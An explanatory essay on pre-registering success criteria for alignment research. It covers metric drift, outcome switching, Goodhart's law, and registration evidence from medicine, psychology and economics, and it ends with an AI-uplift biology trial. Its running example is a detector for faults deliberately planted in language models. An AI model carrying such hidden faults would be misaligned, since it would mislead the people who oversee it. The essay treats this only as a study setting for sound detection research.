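# Pre-registering success criteria for alignment experiments

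## What pre-registration is and how a measure drifts

Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped record of what a study will test, what it will measure and how the researchers will analyse the data, before anyone has seen the results. Clinical trials have long had to be pre-registered, and psychology adopted the practice later, after a run of published findings failed to replicate. *Reproducibility* (2025) observes that AI conferences and journals do not require it. That includes research on alignment, which studies whether AI systems do what people intend and how to tell when they do not.

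Suppose a team wants a detector for hidden faults in language models. It trains one bad habit into each of 200 models, so that it knows which models are faulty, and agrees on a pass mark. The detector must catch 90% of the planted faults, with false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models, and it must beat the best existing detector on the same set. It catches 168 of the 200, or 84%, while the existing detector catches 172. Some months later the team publishes a paper that leads with a different figure, an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure is accurate, and typical of a detector that catches 84% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate, but readers never learn about the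 90% target.

A success criterion, such as the team's pass mark, has three parts: a measure (the share of planted faults caught at a given false-alarm rate), a comparison (the best existing detector) and a threshold (90%). Any of them can change once the results are in. The team replaced its measure with AUROC, but it could also have kept the measure's name and changed which faults it counted. Suppose 20 of the models carried one kind of fault, and the detector found only 6 of those. Excluding that kind as unrealistic would raise the score from 84% to exactly 90%, or 162 out of 180. The comparison changes if the team compares its detector with a simple keyword filter instead, or spends weeks tuning its own detector and an afternoon tuning its rival's. The threshold changes if the abstract claims only that the detector "catches more than four faults in five", which lowers the bar from 90%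 to 80%.

Metric drift is a change in the measure or threshold that researchers make in response to the results and do not report as a change. An unreported change of comparison has the same effect. Failing to report the change matters as much as making it, because plans also go wrong for honest reasons. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical psychologist who registers a study of 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep during the session, which her plan did not consider. Any such departure from a registered plan is a deviation. If she reports and explains it, readers can judge how much it matters.

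Several older terms describe parts of the same problem. Selective reporting is measuring many things and publishing the ones that came out well. Outcome switching is registering one primary outcome, the measure that will decide the main question, and then reporting a different one as primary. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, changes the claim itself. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. Stefan and Schönbrodt's *Big little lies* (2023) distinguishes it from p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps the hypothesis and reworks the analysis until a statistical test comes out significant, but admits that the boundary is blurry. The detector team would be close to p-hacking if it searched for a score on which "our detector works" comes out true, and it would be HARKing if it wrote an introduction saying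 that the aim had always been to rank models by suspicion.

A measure can drift without bad faith. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", sees a benefit on one of five health outcomes, and concludes that this outcome was the relevant one all along. People misremember what they expected, and a vague prediction makes that easy.

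### Ten chances to pass

Suppose the new detector is in truth no better than its rival, and the team compares the two with a conventional significance test, under which a worthless method passes 5% of the time. With one measure the risk of a false pass is 5%. With ten independent measures, each fails to pass with probability 0.95, and all ten fail with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.60. The chance that at least one passes is

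$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Stefan and Schönbrodt reached roughly the same 40% by simulation, with ten uncorrelated outcome measures and no true effect. Larger samples gave no protection.

Real measures are seldom independent. AUROC and the share of faults caught come from the same detector's scores on the same models, so a lucky draw that raises one tends to raise the other, and testing the second adds less false-positive risk than an independent test would. If the ten measures were perfectly correlated, the risk would be 5%, the same as for a single measure. Mild correlation lowers the risk only a little. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (Ulrich and Miller, 2020) puts the false-positive rate at 34% for ten measures correlated at 0.2, using one-tailed tests.

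A reader who knows about all ten measures can correct for them. Requiring significance at the 0.5% level for each one brings the overall false-positive risk back to about 4.9%. But readers can't make this correction if they aren't told how many measures were tried. Nosek and colleagues illustrate this with a single significant result, which carries weight if it was the only test and is nearly worthless if it was one of 200, though the two look identical when the other tests go unreported.

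The damage this does depends on how many of the ideas under test are good. Ulrich and Miller doubt that questionable practices explain most failed replications, partly because a search also raises the chance of detecting real effects. Their formula gives the share of passes that are false. If half of all proposed detectors work, and an honest single test recognises a working one 80% of the time, about 6% of passes are false. If everyone instead searches ten independent measures, and the search never misses a working detector, the share rises to 29%. If only one detector in ten works, the share is 36% with a single test and 78% with the search. So the base rate matters a great deal, as they argue, but searching substantially raises the share of false passes at either base rate.

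These calculations apply only loosely to alignment experiments. Each additional measure still gives a method another chance to pass, but a pass mark such as "catches 90%" has no built-in 5% error rate, and usually nobody knows how often a useless method would reach it.

Choosing a measure is only one of the decisions a researcher makes. Analytic flexibility, or researcher degrees of freedom, is the set of defensible decisions that can each change the result, such as which cases to exclude, how to define a hit, and which model to run. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely a social media post will spread. With the same data and model specification, accuracy is close to 100% when the task is to predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, but the model explains about 35% of the variation when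 the task is to predict the number of re-posts. The gap arises because very few posts reach ten, so a model that always answered "no" would also be highly accurate.

Researchers have more design choices in experiments on language models, and each is cheaper to try. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the handling of outliers, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring. She points out that running another version of such an experiment takes seconds, costs pennies and does not show up in the published paper.

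Counting the analyses a team ran is not enough to interpret a result either, because a researcher may run a single test that she chose after looking at the data and would have chosen differently had the data looked different. Nosek and colleagues conclude that nobody can then say what the significance level means. One response is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of the analysis and report all the results. Bell and Kampman (2021) recommend it in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, even for researchers who have registered a plan, since following one plan does not show what the other versions would have found.

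### What each safeguard locks

Machine learning already has a safeguard, the held-out test set. Researchers fit models on one portion of the data, choose among them on a second, and score the chosen model once on a third portion that neither they nor the model have seen. This fixes the data for the final test, but researchers can still change the metric, the threshold and the rival method. It also works only if they use the test set once. Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students, who had just spent the session using a pre-registration form, what they would do after a disappointing test score. Three described going back to the test data in ways that could make the estimate unreliable if they did not report it in full. Vaccaro notes that a behavioural experiment on a language model may have nothing to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

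A researcher pre-registers a study by filing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan with an independent registry, which dates the document and can keep it private for a time. She can still depart from the plan afterwards, but anyone can compare it with the paper. The detector team's plan would have included the 90% figure.

Vague wording weakens a pre-registration. Thompson's (2024) Oxford workshop slides, *Preregistration and Registered Reports*, give the example "We expect to collect data from 100 subjects", which does not specify whether the 100 are counted before or after exclusions, or what happens if 110 turn up. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* argues that even registered tests rarely remove all flexibility, and that more practice is unlikely to fix this. Researchers can also register a bad procedure, such as trying exclusion rules one after another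 until the result is significant, though Nosek and colleagues say this is easy to spot.

In a registered report, researchers submit the introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they run the study. If reviewers approve the question and design, the journal gives an "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the results show. After the study, a second round of review checks the finished paper against the plan. Researchers must report every deviation and get the editor's approval for any that could change the conclusions, according to *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022). Unlike plain pre-registration, the format addresses the tendency of null results to go unpublished. More than 300 journals offer it, and in June 2026 *Nature* opened it to every discipline the journal covers, as its publisher announced in *Nature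 expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026).

Both formats allow a researcher to explore the data, but they separate confirmatory research, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory research, which looks for claims worth testing. *Preregistration of exploratory research* explains that the two are kept apart because the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it. The AUROC of 0.97 may well be the detector team's most useful finding, but it belongs under an "exploratory" heading and should be followed by a new experiment with 200 fresh faults and AUROC as the registered measure.

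*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that pre-registration is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can harm it. It is right that pre-registration is not necessary, since a researcher who reported every test and every choice could draw valid conclusions without it. But outsiders would have only her word that the report was complete, and a dated plan gives them something to check it against.

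### When the measure stays put and is still wrong

Metric drift is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes the popular version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In metric drift, the researcher changes the measure to suit the result. Under Goodhart's law, the measure stays the same, but it is only a proxy for the quantity that matters, and effort spent on raising the proxy stops raising that quantity.

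Suppose the detector team had registered its 90% and kept to it, then spent a year improving the detector against planted faults. Planting any fault may leave the same faint trace in a model. A detector that learned to recognise that trace could go from 84% to 97% without getting better at finding faults that arise by accident. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal. In the strong form, over-optimising harms the goal, so the detector would get worse at finding natural faults as its score rose. They prove that the form depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are rare but not negligible (a long-tailed distribution), hard optimisation tends to select them, because they produce the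 highest scores.

Pre-registration doesn't prevent this. Hofman and colleagues point out that one can pre-register a metric that is a poor proxy for real-world success. Pre-registration can also make matters worse, because a registration may be mistaken for proof of rigour and can hold people to a choice they have come to think is wrong. One of the six students had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean, decided during the work that the mode (the most common value) was better, and stuck with the mean because of the protocol. Researchers can avoid being bound this way by reporting the registered analysis and the better one side by side, with the reason for the second, but they have to know that the rules allow it.

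Poor fixed measures are common in AI. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Their paper, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), reports recurring problems with construct validity, which is whether a test represents what it is supposed to measure. For safety, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" in which researchers reduce an abstract idea such as harmlessness to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Of the safety benchmarks it surveyed, 143 (68%) test only single exchanges, which is not how people use these systems where safety is at stake.

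Alignment researchers often have to invent a proxy and then decide what counts as a good score on it. For example, interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, sometimes by finding the small group of components, called a circuit, that carries out a task. For a large model, they have no known correct explanation to compare theirs against, so they rely on proxies such as how much of the behaviour survives when they disable everything outside the circuit.

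Scalable oversight research looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, such as giving the supervisor an AI assistant or having two models argue opposite sides before a judge. As a stand-in for such work, experimenters use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They must also decide whether the assisted judge has to beat an unaided person, the AI working alone, or both.

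Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as a copyrighted book or instructions for making a pathogen, without retraining it from scratch or damaging its other abilities. A model that has stopped answering questions on a subject may still hold the knowledge. Researchers have variously asked that the model give wrong answers, resemble a model that was never trained on the material, or resist attempts to restore the knowledge.

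## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest record of registering studies. Its first trial registries date from the 1960s and were meant to help clinicians recruit patients, according to the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*. Reformers later saw them as a remedy for null results often going unpublished. In the United States, a 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators must state a trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules, and primary and secondary outcomes. Shortly after 2001, many major journals began to require registration for publication.

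### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

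The later trials also suggest what investigators could have reported without a registered primary outcome. In 12 of the 25, some other cardiovascular measure showed a significant benefit. If none of those 12 overlap with the two successes, investigators free to choose their headline measure could have claimed a positive result in 14 trials, or 56%, almost exactly the earlier rate. This shows that earlier investigators could have chosen their measures this way, but it doesn't prove that they did, because they left no registrations to check.

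Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Selective publication is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all trials of this size get published. Maziarz cites the study as evidence that registries reduced publication bias, but Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials to avoid that bias. They acknowledge that ordinary heart care improved over the period, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show an added benefit.

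Another possibility is that the trials changed what they measured. Many early trials judged a treatment by a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may be easier to shift than the number of deaths. A rough sorting of the primary outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list gives these counts of trials showing a benefit:

| Primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published 2000 or later |
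|---|---|---|
| Deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Bodily measurements | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The mix of outcomes did change, but the fall is just as steep among trials that counted deaths and other serious events.

Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, but their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000. Most investigators had therefore planned their trials before the registry could have influenced them. Maziarz adds that ClinicalTrials.gov did not collect primary outcomes at first. Reporting guidelines also became stricter in the same years. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

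Other studies of registration in medicine have had mixed results. An unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in the distribution of p-values near the significance cut-offs after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced the bias in favour of a sponsor's drug.

### Checking papers against their registrations

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, comparing the outcomes investigators had planned with those they reported. They used the protocol written before the trial began or, if none was public, the registry entry. They did not count a changed outcome as an error if the paper disclosed the change.

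The investigators reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes correctly as primary, but reported only 55% of their 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added, without saying so, 365 unplanned outcomes, more than five per trial. Of the 67 papers, 58 (87%) contained at least one undisclosed discrepancy.

These figures do not measure how many conclusions were wrong. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy affected a trial's message, and they counted a missing secondary outcome towards the 87% just as they did a switched primary outcome. Accuracy also differed widely between journals. *The New England Journal of Medicine* reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, while the *British Medical Journal* reported one of four, though it published only three trials in the period. An earlier review they cite gives a better idea of how often the main result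 is affected. Across 27 studies, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. In the eight studies that checked which results the switching favoured, it favoured significant ones in half the trials.

Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 papers. The journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They had a point about planned outcomes, but the reporting guidelines already permit any change that the paper declares. *The New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, though each comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven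 hours.

Outcome switching is still common. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, by Song, Jespersen and colleagues, examined 127 observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive a treatment with patients who did not. All were registered between 2014 and 2016, within a month of starting. Researchers had changed a primary outcome in 60 of them (47%), and only one of the 60 papers gave a reason. Of the 54 studies that did more than omit a planned outcome, 43 (80%) switched in a direction that favoured significant results.

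Song and colleagues also looked at how precisely the researchers had defined their outcomes. A complete definition had to include the variable, the way of analysing it (such as change from the start of the study), the statistic that summarises each group, and the time point. Only 23 of the 127 registrations (18%) included all four. An outcome registered only as "blood pressure", for example, could mean the average at six months, the average fall over a year, or the share of patients below some limit, and a researcher could choose among these later without visibly departing from the plan.

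### Fewer successes in registered reports

Psychologists have gone further than medicine by adopting registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before the results exist. In *An excess of positive results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. Researchers reported support for the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

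Bias is the obvious explanation for the gap. Psychologists may leave disappointing results unpublished, or rework the analysis until it supports their hypothesis, and the registered format makes both much harder. But the two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. The format's early advocates promoted it partly as a way to publish direct replications, which Nosek and Lakens's *Registered Reports* (2014) defends as useful even when they fail. People often choose to replicate a finding because they doubt it. Guaranteed publication also makes it safer to test a hypothesis that is unlikely to be true.

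Some arithmetic shows how much this could explain. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let $W$ be the statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, and no bias of any kind, the share of studies that report support is

$$\pi W + 0.05\,(1-\pi).$$

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. At that level, 44% support implies that about half the hypotheses in the registered reports were true, which is quite believable. But honest reporting at 80% power could not produce the 96% support in ordinary papers, because support would reach only 80% even if every hypothesis were true. Reaching 96% would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have power above 96%.

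So the difference in hypotheses can account for only part of the gap. Even in the registered reports that were not replications, researchers found support for the first hypothesis only about half the time.

Replication studies give an independent check on the ordinary literature. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*, repeated tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, and 151 of them (55%) found a significant result in the same direction. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared meta-analyses, which pool published studies, with large multi-laboratory replications of the same 15 psychology findings. The pooled effect estimates were on average about three times as large as those from the replications. If the ordinary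 papers had merely tested safer hypotheses, their findings should have held up better than this.

### Registration without a detailed plan

Economists treat registration and planning as separate steps. Researchers who use the American Economic Association's registry enter a few basic facts about a trial and can choose to attach a pre-analysis plan that sets out the hypotheses, variables and statistical models, which about half do. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore study the two steps separately in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials, and 44 of the 83 had a plan.

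One of their methods compares the number of results just above the significance cut-off with the number just below it. If researchers and journals ignored the cut-off, the two numbers should be about equal. A surplus just above it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, or that journals favoured significant results. The surplus was no smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones.

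A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than an insignificant one. The ratio was 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for unregistered trials, so registration alone made almost no difference. But among registered trials, the ratio was 1.38 for those with a plan and 2.09 for those without. The share of results just over the 5% cut-off was also about 10 percentage points lower for registered trials with a plan than for those without.

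The evidence in favour of plans is weaker than these ratios suggest. The groups are small, and Brodeur and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they added it after registering their own study. The difference disappears at the 10% cut-off. Trials with plans also did not have significantly fewer barely significant results than unregistered trials. Researchers who choose to write a plan may simply be more careful, and Brodeur and colleagues warn, with Goodhart's law in mind, that the link between plans and credibility might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

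Their close reading of the registrations helps explain why registration alone did so little. They counted a trial as registered if the entry preceded the end of the trial, and only 29 of the 83 trials had an entry before the start. Many entries were vague, naming "health outcomes", for example, rather than the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the published estimates concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Published outcomes matched the registration more often when it was vague (74%) than when it was specific (68%), presumably because almost any outcome fits a vague entry.

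### Plans that did not bind

Similar gaps appear in psychology, where a registration is supposed to include an analysis plan. Maziarz cites two surveys by van den Akker and colleagues. The first (2023) found that researchers left out at least one registered hypothesis when reporting about half of the psychology experiments. The second (2024) found that plans often lacked detail and that researchers frequently deviated from them without disclosing it.

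Some gaps are hard to avoid. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024) observed medical researchers in the Netherlands as they ran a registered trial, and saw them make some decisions without considering any alternative, and people can't register a choice they don't know they are making. Lakens (2024) argues that some deviations improve a study, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. He also thinks it is too early to test whether registered studies are less biased, as long as deviations are common and plans are vague.

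The best-known failure involved some of registration's leading advocates. In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, who was first author on *The Preregistration Revolution*. They had tried to replicate 16 newly discovered effects in social and behavioural science, with a success rate of 86%. They credited this to "rigour-enhancing practices" (confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and open methods), as *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) recounts.

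Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's files. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* reports that the project set out to study the "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon can make it fade, rather than the replication rate. The paper stated that the analyses behind its headline claim were registered, but they were not. In effect, its authors had switched outcomes in a paper that recommended registration. Bak-Coleman and Devezer also objected that an observational study could not show that the rigorous practices had caused the high replication rate.

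One rival explanation was that the 16 effects replicated because they were obvious. Protzko and colleagues described a test of this in an appeal to the journal before publication, which later became public as the *Decline Effect Appeal Letter* (2024). They had asked 1,180 people to predict the results of the team's studies and of a comparison set in which only half the findings had replicated. People found both sets equally hard to predict. This is some evidence that the effects were not obvious, but it does not identify which practice, if any, made them replicable.

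The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who posts under her first name on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reviewed the paper for the investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, she quotes the retraction notice, whose reasons include the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The paper also stated that the researchers had registered their pilot studies, but she found registrations for only a handful. *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the researchers as saying they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". One of the critics, commenting on Jessica's post, disagreed that this was a mistake and said that the paper had obscured the study's original purpose.

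The registered documents did help outsiders show what had changed. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam magazine, checked the project's public repository in March 2024 and found a plan for analysing the replications, but no registration of the causal claim. By then the paper had already passed peer review, although two reviewers had complained about missing details on the pilot studies.

### Does a registered test improve a weak theory?

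Some critics think that registration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test can only be as informative as the link between the theory and the hypothesis. Suppose a psychologist holds that feeling powerful makes people take risks. She registers a prediction that volunteers who recall a time when they were in charge will bet more money in a gambling game. If they don't, she can say that the memory did not make them feel powerful enough, or that gambling is the wrong kind of risk. If they do, many other theories may predict the same result. Registration prevents her from changing the prediction afterwards, but it doesn't make her theory specific enough to be shown wrong. On this view, psychologists should work on theories that explain more and predict more exactly.

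The argument is right that registration can't supply a good theory, and its defenders mostly accept this. They claim a narrower use for it. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) hold that tests of a theory need registration to be credible but exploratory work does not. Gelman, replying to Jessica, wrote that tools of this kind can make good science better but can't rescue bad science. He also suggested that they could help indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run poor studies if they can no longer get impressive results from them.

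The psychology figures partly support that reply. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, argues that science progresses by being wrong, and that a literature in which nearly every hypothesis succeeds gives researchers little chance to discover their errors. Registered reports contain many more failed hypotheses, and theorists can learn from these, but they learn less if the theory was too loose to rule out the failure. Better theories and registered tests are therefore complementary.

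Scholars also disagree about whether readers need to know when a researcher made her choices. Lakens (2019) argues that registration lets readers judge the severity of a test, meaning how likely the test was to expose a false prediction. A test that the researcher chose because she had already seen it succeed had no chance of exposing a false prediction. Rubin (2020) answers that researchers can establish credibility without a record of the order of events. Rubin (2025) adds that a registration helps readers judge severity only if it allows no deviations. That seems too strict, since a reader who knows what changed and why can still judge much of the test. His objection is stronger when researchers do not disclose their deviations, which the surveys suggest is common.

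### Searching first and registering afterwards

Maziarz makes an objection that would hold even if every plan were complete and every researcher followed it. He argues that journals reward findings that differ from what is already in print, and that results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. Researchers therefore have a reason to choose, before they register, the design most likely to give a publishable answer. He calls this practice "pre-hacking".

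His examples come mostly from drug trials. A sponsor can work out which patients benefit most from a treatment and register a trial that enrols only them. Investigators testing an older antihistamine can register a sugar pill as the comparison, even though a placebo that causes a dry mouth, as the drug does, could raise the response in the control group and shrink the measured benefit. Either trial would look impeccable in a registry, and its p-value would be correct for the question tested, but the investigators would have determined much of the answer by choosing that question.

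Trying several designs before registering one is legitimate exploratory work. But researchers mislead readers if they pick a design that favours a result and then present that result as if it held for all reasonable designs.

Maziarz's argument also applies to a field of honest teams. If 20 teams each register and run one test of a treatment that does nothing, on average one will find a significant effect, and the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If journals prefer surprising results, readers are likely to see that team's paper rather than the others.

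Registries offer a partial answer, because a reader can count all 20 registrations and see that 19 found nothing. Maziarz replies that counting corrects only for chance, and that differences between the teams' registered designs can shift the results by more than random error. He cites Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), who pooled 19 social science studies and found that differences in design affected the estimates about as much as differences in analysis, and considerably more than differences in population.

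He does not recommend abandoning registration, which he accepts reduces publication bias and makes p-hacking harder, but he objects that it leaves the incentives and the fragility of results unchanged. He suggests mainly testing interventions whose effects are large enough to survive changes in design, and using multiverse analysis. Harder (2020) proposes extending that method to data collection, so that a study would include several defensible designs from the start.

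## Two trials of AI assistance

The AI safety experiments most like clinical trials are uplift studies, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, then compare how they do. These studies measure how AI affects people's performance and give no evidence about whether a model is aligned. They matter for safety because AI might help amateurs do dangerous laboratory work or speed up the development of AI itself. Researchers running them can borrow methods from medicine, including filing a primary outcome in a registry before the first participant starts.

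### Beginners in a laboratory

By 2025 language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear how much they could help a beginner with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested this, run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus, using harmless materials. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

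Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants began. The primary outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, and the planned test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI. They registered a full statistical analysis plan after the trial had started.

A plan filed that late would normally give weak protection, because the investigators might already have seen which way the results were going. Blinding made up for much of this weakness. Participants submitted samples under secret codes to two couriers who had no role in scoring or analysis, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before scoring them. The investigators could see that few people were succeeding, but not which group those people were in. They finished the plan and the analysis code before they learned the assignments.

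They also replaced the registered test with Fisher's exact test, which remains valid when successes are rare. After the last session, they cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach it reliably. Lowering a pass mark after the data are in is usually metric drift, but in this trial, provided the blinding held, the investigators could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. They disclosed the change in the paper.

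Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This was the primary outcome, and it showed no sign of a benefit from AI (one-sided P = 0.759). The secondary outcomes were success rates on four individual tasks, and none differed significantly. Cell culture came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

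### The headline that registration ruled out

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned. The model used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The abstract reports this estimate after the primary result and labels it post hoc.

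Without a registered primary outcome, they could have led with any of several results:

| Result | Status | With AI | Without AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | Primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | Secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | Supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
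| Average time to succeed at cell culture | Planned, exploratory | 33.3 days | 39.3 days | P = 0.02 |
| Success on a typical task, all tasks pooled | Post hoc | 1.4 times as likely | – | 0.74 to 2.62 |

If the pooled estimate had been the headline result, readers would have believed that AI makes a beginner about 40% more likely to succeed at laboratory work. That may turn out to be closer to the truth than "no difference". But the interval runs from a sizeable reduction in success to a large increase, and the model gave a probability of about one in seven that AI did not help. Most readers would have remembered only the 40%. They would also not have known that the same people did slightly worse with AI on the outcome the investigators had chosen beforehand.

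The two significant P values in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Hong and colleagues did not adjust the secondary outcomes for the number of tests, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill. A simple correction for four tests would require P below 0.0125, and the two values are 0.025 and 0.02. The attenders' result also excludes 25 randomised people, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. Hong and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance", which is more than the registered comparison supports.

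A reader who saw only the primary outcome could make the opposite mistake and take "no significant difference" to mean that AI made no difference.

### What the strict outcome cost

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and had chosen a sample large enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI. At that rate, Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. With five successes in the internet group, 13 people in the AI group would have had to succeed for the result to be significant.

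Most of the shortfall came from two of the three tasks. The designers had assumed that people without AI would succeed at cell culture 53% of the time, molecular cloning 58.5% and virus production 42%, but the actual rates were about 55%, 18% and 12%. A primary outcome that requires success at all three tasks cannot be more common than success at the hardest one, so forecast errors on one task were enough to leave the comparison with too little data.

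The trial would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had, to detect a rise from 6.6% to 12% with the intended 90% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 760 people per group. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of the investigators, writing for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

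Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got through the steps of each task, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. A graded outcome like this would have needed fewer participants, because even the many who never finish contribute information. But it is a proxy for the real concern, which is that AI might help a beginner complete the work. Making completion the primary outcome was therefore defensible, but it yielded few data points.

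A strict outcome raises another problem, one less familiar from medicine. Drug companies usually want a significant result, so critics of registration worry that sponsors will choose designs that make success easy. In a safety trial, an AI developer would prefer to find that its model gives no dangerous help, and it could honestly get that result by registering an outcome that almost nobody achieves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped to fund this trial and was consulted on its design, though it had no authority over it. Registration alone cannot dispel the suspicion that the outcome was chosen for this reason, since it would be on file either way. The planned sample size is better evidence of good faith, because the investigators had published their reasons for expecting enough successes.

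### Forecasts as a second yardstick

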